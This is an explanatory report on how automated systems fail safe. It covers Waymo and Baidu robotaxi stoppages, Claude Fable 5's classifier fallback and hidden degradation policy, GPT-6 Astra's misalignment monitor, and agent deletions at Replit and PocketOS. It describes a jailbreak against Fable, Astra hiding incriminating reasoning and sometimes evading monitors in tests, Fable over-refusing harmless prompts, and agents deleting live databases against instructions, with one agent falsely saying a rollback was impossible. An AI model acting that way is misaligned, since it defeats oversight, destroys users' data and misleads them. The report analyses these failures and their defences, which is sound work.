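The county transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a harsher account. It states that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

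The figure of 1,500 cars can't be right. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000, and Waymo's filing lists 829 cars that spent any time in the blackout area between noon and 11 pm. The figure probably came from the 1,593 "stoppage events" in the same filing, nearly two per car. The commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest ended with somebody retrieving it. This fits the city's other number, 63, which is just under 4% of 1,593.

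The corrected figure makes the event look smaller, though still serious. The cars made less than one long stop for every four dark signals they crossed, and Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. But the count doesn't include how long each stop lasted, and a car that blocks a junction for two minutes does much less harm than one that blocks it for forty.

Waymo has been slow to release details about its stalled robotaxis. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative withheld the number of stalled vehicles at a meeting on 9 January, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, its representatives still declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it has for each car.

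### How the queue builds up

The ratio of workers to cars matters because a queue of help requests can grow quickly. Consider a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars whose remote staff can clear 50 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once every 100 minutes of driving on an ordinary day, the staff receive 10 requests a minute and are idle most of the time.

In a blackout, each car sends the staff one request for every ten minutes of driving. If all 1,000 cars are moving, they send 100 requests a minute, twice as many as the staff can clear. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue grows until only 500 cars are moving. Those cars send 50 requests a minute, which the staff can clear. The other 500 are stopped in the street. The staff clear 50 of them a minute, so a typical car waits ten minutes for every ten it drives.

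The result depends heavily on how often the cars send requests. The table ignores the chance that several requests arrive close together, which would add some waiting even in the first row.

| Driving time between requests | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Wait for each car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1,000 | 0 | none |
| 15 minutes | 750 | 250 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 500 | 500 | 10 minutes |
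| 5 minutes | 250 | 750 | 15 minutes |

A fleet can move down this table by itself, because stopped cars cause congestion, which confuses other cars and makes them request help more often. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may answer one from a car that still can't move because the car in front is waiting for its own answer. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, but was speculating about whether this was the problem at Waymo.

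Adding cars does not increase the number that are moving. If the company doubles the fleet to 2,000 without hiring staff, 500 cars are still moving at any time, and the other 1,500 are waiting, each for half an hour. With only 400 cars, the same blackout would produce 40 requests a minute and hardly any queue. A company could therefore test this procedure in real outages for years and find no problem until the fleet became too large for the staff to handle.

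It could also notice too late. In the example, about 200 cars are waiting five minutes after the blackout begins, 316 after ten minutes and 475 after half an hour. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged, and by then the queue in the example would have reached almost its full length.

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

Three months later, another fleet stopped for a different reason. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Chinese technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 vehicles. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was injured, according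 to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

The cause is still unclear. The police called it a suspected system failure, and The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported at the end of April that Baidu had yet to comment. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* gives the best clues. Lu Guanggu, a passenger, was stuck on an elevated section of a ring road, and after about 30 minutes an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars were more likely to have lost contact with Baidu's central system than to have had a failure in their driving software.

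Lu also recalled that the car pulled off the main carriageway once its emergency call system had responded. If so, it had been able to drive all along. One passenger's recollection is weak evidence, but it fits a loss of contact with the company's systems better than a failure of the driving software.

Stopping when the connection fails is a common rule. In the European glossary, remotely operated vehicles begin the minimal risk manoeuvre when the communication link gets too weak. This is reasonable for a single car in a spot with poor reception, especially if it pulls over first, as Zhu said the Wuhan cars should have done. But a fault in the central system can cut off many cars at once, wherever they are.

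### Common-cause failure

A *common-cause failure* occurs when one event disables several things that designers assumed would fail separately. For example, having two engines doesn't protect an aircraft against contaminated fuel, because both engines burn the same fuel.

The calculations behind a robotaxi's safe stop are usually about one car, but Koopman told reporters, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help for a thousandth of the time, independently of the others. On average one car is stopped at any given moment, and the chance that ten or more are stopped is about one in nine million, so a small recovery crew seems enough. If a blackout also affects all of the cars once a year, each car's average record hardly changes, but on that day the crew faces hundreds of stopped cars.

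Cars in a fleet are unusually prone to this because they run the same software and depend on the same remote staff. Human drivers at dark junctions react in many different ways, some of them badly, but they don't all stop to contact the same people for help.

The event that makes robotaxis stop may also make stopping more harmful. On an ordinary afternoon, a parked car delays a few commuters. During the San Francisco blackout, ambulances and fire engines needed the roads partly because of the blackout itself. An earthquake would be much worse, since it could knock out the traffic lights and the phone network together while injured people waited for help. Smith points out that if all wireless communication had been down, Waymo's cars could have received no assistance, however many people the company had on duty.

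### What changed afterwards

Waymo has made two changes that act on the queue directly. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. In the invented example, halving the requests would be enough to remove the queue.

The alert gives Waymo a monitor for the whole fleet, which it lacked before. Like the monitor in an aircraft, it is useful only if it acts early, which for a fleet means when requests start to come in faster than staff can answer them. If staff start calling in cars soon after that point, they may have a few hundred to deal with, which is fewer than they would have an hour later. Waymo retrofitted both changes to a fleet already carrying passengers, apparently quickly, since they were in place by the end of January. But both are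 specific to power cuts, and neither would have helped in Wuhan if the cars there really did lose their connection.

Waymo has also given the dispatchers on its emergency hotline more training and introduced a system for prioritizing operational problems. City officials had complained of slow responses, in one case of almost an hour. Firefighters and police officers have ended up helping to move stopped cars. Waymo knows of two that they moved by hand during the blackout, and the company and the city agree that Waymo shouldn't depend on first responders to do this.

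Regulators in the two countries reacted very differently. China stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles in April, so companies could not expand their fleets or start in new cities. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that local governments also had to tighten their safety reviews. Baidu's Wuhan service was also suspended while local authorities investigated, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities have since resumed issuing permits.

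California let Waymo resume the next day. The state's motor vehicle department said it was drafting rules for remote drivers, while Waymo told the utilities commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking to address. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, take the opposite view. Both want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Cummings also wants backup remote operations for catastrophes. Tying the requirements to fleet size makes sense because the blackout problem appears only above a certain number of cars.

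The definition of the safe state has changed less. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the United Nations rules for automated vehicles, uses the term "mitigated" risk condition instead of "minimal". The new term is more accurate, but like the old one it sets no minimum standard, and Smith had called the upcoming change unfortunate. The proposal covers when companies must report that a car failed to reach this condition. According to its rationale, the rules don't require a report if the car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and they don't define an unsafe place. Under that reporting item alone, companies might not have to report any cars that stop in live traffic lanes.

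### The case for stopping

After the blackout, Fortune (2025) described an online debate about whether the cars were wrong to be cautious, given how unpredictably people drive when the lights fail. The defence of caution is fair, because a stationary car at a junction can't run anybody over. Over 7,000 crossings in one day give plenty of chances for a serious collision, and a company that told its cars to hurry would be blamed for the first one. Even in Wuhan, where the cars stopped in some very bad places, the police reported no injuries.

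Koopman mainly criticizes Waymo. Fortune (2025) reports that Koopman saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the blackout an "operational management failure". On this view, each car did what its designers intended, but Waymo had not prepared for all of them doing so at once. Koopman argues that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that operators could handle an earthquake.

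This is consistent with Koopman's view of the Cruise crash, where the complaint was that the car didn't stand still and wait, because the value of waiting depends on how soon help comes and whether the car can safely stay put. After the collision, a person could have looked at the camera images within seconds, and the car had no urgent reason to move. At a dark junction, with 500 cars in the queue for a person's help, a car gets no answer for ten minutes and blocks the road the whole time.

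The confidence threshold for referring a scan to a doctor, 1 − R/C, also applies here, where C is the harm from a wrong decision and R is the harm from asking. Suppose that wrongly crossing a junction is 10,000 times as bad as a ten-second wait. If answers take ten seconds, the car should ask whenever it is less than 99.99% sure. If a blackout lengthens the wait to ten minutes and the harm grows in proportion, R is 60 times as large and the threshold falls to 99.4%. A car that is 99.7% sure should therefore ask on a normal day but drive on in a blackout. The threshold should be lower still, because each request also lengthens the wait for the cars behind it in the queue.

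Waymo's update moves in this direction by letting cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". It risks replacing a visible harm with one that is harder to measure. Junctions are especially chaotic in a blackout, so a confidence estimate that is accurate on ordinary days may be too high then, when the car relies on it more.

A car that pulls over to the kerb before requesting help avoids much of this trade-off, since a ten-minute wait there mostly inconveniences its own passengers. Smith's expected condition would often require the car to pull over. A car already in the middle of a junction can't do so, though, and a car that has just hit something should stay where it is until a person has looked underneath.

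## Claude Fable 5 and the switch to a less capable model

Refusing to answer can be a safe state for a language model, since it doesn't physically obstruct anyone. But if the developer can't reliably tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, the model has to refuse both, and people with harmless requests get no help. Anthropic chose a milder measure for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. If somebody asks Fable for help with certain dangerous subjects, a weaker Claude model answers instead.

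Fable 5 is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and at some kinds of biological research. Anthropic offered its previous model of this class only to selected organisations that defend important software. It offers the new model in two forms. Fable 5 is for the public and has all the safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted customers and has fewer.

### How the switch works

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers versions up to Fable 5.2, describes what happens in the Claude apps:

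1. *Safety classifiers*, which are smaller AI models separate from Fable, check each request. They also check everything else that Fable reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats.
2. If a classifier detects a restricted subject, such as building malware, it stops Fable from answering. This can happen before the answer starts or partway through it.
3. The app sends the same request to a model from Anthropic's weaker Opus series, in the same conversation.
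4. Opus answers. A notice tells the user about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model.
5. The conversation stays with Opus until the user selects Fable again.

The classifiers are the monitor, and Opus is the fallback. The classifiers check everything Fable reads, so a file can trigger the switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. A user who goes back to Fable may trigger the switch again, since the original request is still in the conversation.

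Opus serves as the fallback only because it can do less harm; nobody has verified it the way engineers can verify an aircraft's simple backup controller. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with Fable, Fable with its safeguards performs about as well on cybersecurity tests as Opus 4.8, the fallback at launch.

A model can be a safe enough fallback for one subject but not for another. Fable's biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. But Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 itself passes riskier cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

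The classifiers can also act too late. If one stops Fable partway through an answer, the user keeps the part that has already arrived.

### What happens to a blocked request

The safe state depends on where the request comes from and what it asks for.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude apps, automatic switching on (the default) | An Opus model answers, with a notice |
| Claude apps, automatic switching off | The conversation pauses, and the user can edit the request or send it to a weaker model |
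| Developer interface, no fallback set (the default) | Refusal, usually with the category of the problem |
| Developer interface, fallback set | The weaker model answers |
| Attempt to extract the model's reasoning | Outright block, with no fallback |

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that other companies' software must set the fallback on every request it sends to Fable through the developer interface, because no setting covers a whole account. A "retry" button that builds its own request can easily leave the fallback out. If several agents work together, only the one that receives the refusal moves to the weaker model.

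Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a refusal arrives as a normal response instead of an error, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. Amazon Web Services' *Claude Fable 5.1* says that this version refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models, and tells customers to plan for refusals as a primary kind of response.

The outright block is meant to prevent *distillation*, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. At launch, Anthropic sent suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8 instead of blocking them. It hasn't explained the change on its help page, but presumably competitors could also benefit from training on Opus's reasoning.

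The rules have changed several times since the launch.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation |
| 11 June | Visible switch for work on building advanced language models, replacing a hidden restriction | Opus 4.8 |
| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | Opus 4.8 |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | Opus 5 for biology |
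| Late 2026 | Rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5 for biology and language-model development, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, none for extracting reasoning |

### The restriction that users could not see

At launch, Fable had one safe mode that took effect without notifying the user. It applied to work on building advanced language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. Under the original rule in the system card, quoted by Willison (2026), who writes a blog about language models, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal calculations or using a slightly fine-tuned version.

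*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe the risk was.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's later explanation for hiding the restriction. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so a visible filter has to be robust, and building one takes time. A hidden filter can be much narrower and very rarely block legitimate requests, and Anthropic could ship it sooner.

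Hiding the restriction helps against an adversary, who would otherwise learn a lot from each failed attempt. But it also deliberately made failures silent. A user who triggered the restriction by mistake got a poor answer and had no reason to complain, edit the request or try another model. Although the restriction affected very few requests, anybody doing related work had to wonder whether a weak answer was Fable's best.

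Researchers and developers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their research.

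Within two days, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It replaced the hidden restriction with the ordinary switch to Opus 4.8, and warned that more harmless requests might trigger the switch as a result. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic now charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model answers, including requests in this category. Attackers can therefore be charged for probing the safeguards, but honest customers can also be charged for requests that are blocked by mistake.

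The notice ended the deception but didn't address the other complaint. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still lets itself use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on whether Anthropic is more careful than the developers it slows down, which a classifier can't determine. Willison wanted the company to drop the whole category.

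### Why Anthropic started with a broad filter

Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked, even though it knew most were harmless. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that dangerous and useful biology are hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. A malicious user can present a weapons project as this kind of research.

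A precise classifier takes many rounds of training and testing. Anthropic says that finishing this work first would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. A broad filter let the company release the model immediately and narrow the restriction later.

This was a small loss for biologists compared with waiting, since they could still get answers from Opus 4.8. But they lost access to the strongest model for biology, the field where Anthropic expects AI to do the most good. Even after the August update, Anthropic says Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

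People outside biology had a better reason to complain. Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that Fable was refusing harmless questions. This may be because the classifiers also check memory and files, which can contain something that looks risky even when the user only sends a greeting. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

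### Few dangerous requests, many false trips

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 95 dangerous requests and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 106 is correct.

The table compares this hypothetical filter with two others. The broader one flags more requests, both harmless and dangerous. The more precise one flags 85% fewer harmless requests and still catches as many dangerous ones.

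| Filter | Dangerous requests caught | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Broader | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| More precise | 95 | 5 | 1,500 | 6% |

The broader filter catches four more dangerous requests and flags 39,996 more harmless ones, or about 10,000 for each extra catch. It is worth using only if answering a dangerous request is more than about 10,000 times as bad as sending a harmless one to Opus. That seems plausible for a request that could help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not for one that could help someone deface a website.

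The quality of the fallback matters as much as the filter, because a better fallback lets the developer use a broader filter without making things worse for users. If each false trip produced a refusal five times as annoying as an answer from Opus, the broader filter would be worth using only if a dangerous answer was 50,000 times as bad as the Opus answer.

At launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, a rate that depends on how many requests each session contains. If each request independently had a 1% chance of being flagged by mistake, a session of five requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one mistaken flag, and a software agent's session of 100 requests would have a 63% chance. Real flags tend to cluster in particular sessions, so the true figure would be lower, but long tasks are still more likely to be flagged than short chats.

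A second check can reduce false trips. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes this arrangement for Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards. A probe, a small detector attached to the model's internal calculations, checks every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which checks both the input and the output. In the example, the second model would check only about 10,000 requests instead of a million, so the developer could use a slower and better one. If it cleared 90% of the harmless requests and wrongly cleared 2% of the dangerous ones, 93 correct flags and about 1,000 false trips would remain.

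### Moving the boundary

Anthropic made the cybersecurity filter stricter before it relaxed the biology one. Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, and used it to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable for all users until 1 July.

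Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. By this account, the jailbreak reached only the "safety margin", which consists of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Like the extra metres in the drone's stopping distance, the margin leaves room for error, so a small classifier mistake or a minor jailbreak lets through a request from the margin rather than a dangerous one.

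Anthropic had a strong interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but the comparison with other models is a good test of how serious it was, because an answer that older models also give adds little danger. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

The August update, by contrast, relaxed the biology safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should block, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable now answers many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, but requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model.

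The 85% reduction measures only how often the switch happens. A worse filter could achieve the same reduction by missing more of the dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from greater precision and how much from accepting more risk.

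### Stopping GPT-6 Astra in the middle of a task

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a safe mode that addresses a different problem. Fable's classifiers look mainly for dangerous subjects and users who misuse the model. OpenAI also has classifiers against misuse, but its *misalignment monitoring* looks for cases where Astra itself goes beyond what the user asked, for example by sending private data somewhere or deleting files. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the monitor checks the model's written reasoning as well as its actions and can stop a task automatically.

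A weaker model would be a poor fallback, since it might misunderstand the same instructions. Astra's safe state is a halted task. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, users can sometimes read the findings and let the task continue while the monitor stays active. In other cases, such as on mobile, the chat ends permanently. The developer interface has no general way to resume a stopped conversation.

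The monitor runs while Astra works, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that a stop doesn't undo earlier actions. Even an alert that the system has registered a block doesn't confirm that the work has stopped. Checking each action before it runs, as an aircraft's monitor does, would be much safer but would make Astra wait at every step.

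Developers also influence whether the safe mode exists. The monitor can stop a conversation only if their software preserves the conversation's context in certain ways. With other methods, it can only send alerts, and it doesn't cover Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces. This coverage seems narrower than the claim in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that the company monitors all external use of Astra with tools.

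The trigger also has a weakness, because a monitor that relies on the model's own account of its reasoning is less independent than one that measures an aircraft's height. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. But OpenAI also found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and the company treats the monitor as a second layer behind the model's training.

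### If the classifier is unavailable

Anthropic's help pages on model switching and the guide by Bricken and colleagues don't specify whether Fable fails closed or open when a classifier crashes or is overloaded.

If a developer has set up a fallback to Opus but Opus is overloaded, the refusal stands, so this part of the system fails closed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, documents a similar rule for its model-testing software. In that software, only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers the fallback, and if every model in the chain declines, the user gets the last refusal.

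OpenAI's developer documentation doesn't cover an outage of its monitor either. It does warn that the monitor can miss problems and tells developers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for important actions.

### Why the company has to host the model

A Fable user can turn off the switch to Opus, but not the classifiers. Only Anthropic can remove the classifiers, as it does for some vetted organisations, because they run on servers that Anthropic controls or that its cloud partners operate. The classifiers are separate from the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same learned parameters, so a thief who copied those parameters would get the model without the classifiers.

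Anthropic warns in its system card that a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing its parameters.

Hosting also lets the company change the safe mode after release. Anthropic could replace the classifiers in June and August without asking users to install anything. It could also withdraw the whole model. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off every customer because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. If people had been able to download Fable, their copies would have kept running, with or without a classifier.

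## Software agents that delete data, and the restricted modes added afterwards

A chatbot's bad answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but a software agent edits files, runs commands and sends requests to other companies' computers by itself, often faster than anyone can follow. Claude Fable 5 switches to a weaker model, and OpenAI's monitor halts Astra's task. Neither response brings back a deleted file, so an agent's safe state also has to deal with the actions it has already taken.

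### A deletion during a code freeze

Replit runs a service on which people build and host apps by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app this way. The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a running system. SaaStr says the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything.

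The agent also wrote that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. This was wrong, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the data was real but the app was a demonstration, and Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

Replit could recover the data by rewinding the database. Neon, the company that then hosted Replit's databases, typically kept up to seven days of changes, so Replit could return a database to any moment in that period. But SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent confidently gave a wrong answer about rewinding, the only way to repair the damage, and a more trusting user might have started again from nothing.

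When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked over empty query results. A language model will produce an explanation for almost anything, so this reply is weak evidence about the cause. The deletion was possible because Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running an app, so an agent that was supposed to experiment could also delete customers' data.

### What Replit added

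Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, promised separate databases for testing and live use, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent could only plan. Tessl reports that Replit introduced the separate databases the following Monday. Replit (2025) announced Plan mode in September.

Replit's *Development and production databases* sets out the current rules. The agent can read live data through a copy that Replit keeps up to date, but it can't change the live database. It can change the test database, and when the user publishes the app, Replit applies any changes in table structure to the live database. An agent that removes a column during testing could therefore still destroy live data. Replit flags such changes, lets the user try the app on a copy of the live database with the changes applied, and waits for approval.

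This is a good arrangement, but the user has to understand the question, and many of Replit's customers use it because they can't program. If the agent has renamed a table and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the data.

Restoring data is easier than it was. Replit keeps 7 or 28 days of history for live databases, depending on the customer's plan (*Data recovery*). But the database and the app's code have to be restored separately, and a user who restores only one can end up with code that doesn't match the data.

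Replit's *Plan Mode* describes a safe mode in which the agent can discuss the app without changing its code or data. The user decides when to enter and leave the mode, and is its only monitor. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it would enforce a code freeze.

Replit took much longer to extend the database separation to older apps. Some copied apps had shared a database with the original, and Replit did not shut those databases down until June 2026. Replit still tells users how to check whether an older app's test and live versions share a database.

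### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-hire companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request. The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

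The Daily WTF quotes Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, as saying that the agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete live data at Railway, the company that hosted the database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says that the backups were on the same storage volume as the data, and that the newest one PocketOS could recover was three months old.

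*AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, in Computing, reports a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware says that Railway at first indicated it couldn't recover the data. A few days later Railway recovered it, apparently in full. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that the company keeps further disaster backups at another site.

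Railway already protected against this kind of mistake when a person deleted a volume through its website. It waited 48 hours before erasing anything, and the person could undo the deletion. If a program sent the same command, Railway erased the volume at once. Engineers had long sent such commands from scripts, which normally delete only what their authors told them to. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to commands from programs, and it delays the deletion of backups too.

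Crane emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. This seems right, because Railway changed how deletion works for all its customers within days, while nobody knows how to train a model that never deletes data by mistake.

### The last checkpoint and fewer permissions

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the files, data and notes an agent is working with. An agent's safe state combines the last good checkpoint with reduced permissions. Both are needed because an agent restored with the same instructions and permissions may well repeat its mistake, while reducing its permissions alone leaves the damage in place. Nowaczyk's *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) adds a handover to a person. When a check fails, the agent takes no action, gives a short explanation and passes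 the case on.

A checkpoint can restore only what the system controls, such as an edited file. Once a payment has reached somebody else's account, the sender needs a *compensating action*, such as a refund, which may take days or fail. Nobody can take back an email that a customer has read or a secret that has left the company.

Engineers can make some of these actions reversible. If deletion is delayed, data can be recovered as long as somebody notices before the delay ends. PocketOS noticed at once because its customers couldn't work. But if an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 6 pm on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 6 pm on Sunday, before anyone is back in the office. Replit allows seven days to restore a removed database. A company can also hold outgoing emails and payments for a while, though this makes them slower.

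An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person's approval before it takes an irreversible action. It works best when requests are rare. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in an eight-hour day, and five of them are irreversible. If every action needs approval, the person gets about one request a minute and will soon click "yes" without reading. If only the irreversible actions need it, the person has time to look at each request.

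An agent with narrow credentials can't perform the destructive action at all. Railway offers tokens that work for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and customers can limit a project token to a single environment. A token for the staging environment could not have deleted PocketOS's live database. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process didn't make it obvious which kind to choose, and that the easiest route produced a token with too many permissions.

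### A task stopped at step eight

In an invented example, a car-hire company is closing a branch and asks an agent to move the branch's 40 bookings elsewhere. At step 3, the agent picks a branch with a similar name in the wrong city. Step 8 needs approval, and the manager who reads the request notices the mistake.

| Step | Action | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the 40 bookings | Nothing to undo |
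| 2 | Copy them into a working file | Yes, from a checkpoint |
| 3 | Assign each booking to a new branch | Yes, from a checkpoint |
| 4 | Change the bookings in the live database | Yes, by restoring the database |
| 5 | Refund €20 to each customer | Only by charging them again |
| 6 | Email each customer the new address | No, it can only send a correction |
| 7 | Delete the old branch's price list | Yes, for 48 hours |
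| 8 | Cancel the old branch's insurance | Not carried out |
| 9 | Update the website | Not started |
| 10 | Write a report | Not started |

Suppose the system saved checkpoints before steps 1, 4 and 7, and the agent made its mistake at step 3. The last two checkpoints contain the mistake, so the company has to go back to the first. Restoring the whole database would also erase any bookings customers had made since then, unless somebody copies them across.

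The rollback also leaves the database showing the old bookings, while 40 customers have emails sending them to the wrong city. If it erased the agent's record of steps 5 and 6, an agent that restarts the task will refund everyone a second time, for another €800. Nowaczyk recommends giving tool calls *idempotency keys*, which are unique labels that let a payment system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The company also needs a log stored outside the checkpoint, so that staff know which customers to write to.

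Changing the order of the steps would have helped more than any of this. If the agent had left the refunds and emails until last and asked for approval of both together, the manager would have seen the wrong city before any customer did.

### SafeHarness's five permission levels

A *harness* is the program that gives a language model tools and carries out its requests. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the checkpoint and the reduced permissions into a harness that takes away an agent's tools one class at a time.

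| Level | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything, including destructive actions |
| 1 | Read, write, run programs and use the network |
| 2 | Read, write and run programs |
| 3 | Read and write |
| 4 | Read only |

Whenever the model proposes an action, the harness goes through these steps:

1. Every third step, it saves a checkpoint of the files and the agent's memory.
2. It checks that the current level allows the tool, that the agent's token for the tool is still valid, and that nobody has altered the tool's description. A token lasts ten minutes or 50 uses.
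3. A set of fixed rules gives the action a risk score between 0 and 1. The harness normally allows anything below 0.3 and blocks anything from 0.7 up. Dropping a database scores 0.95.
4. For scores in between, a second language model judges whether the action is safe. If it answers "unsafe", the harness blocks the action and moves the agent down one level.
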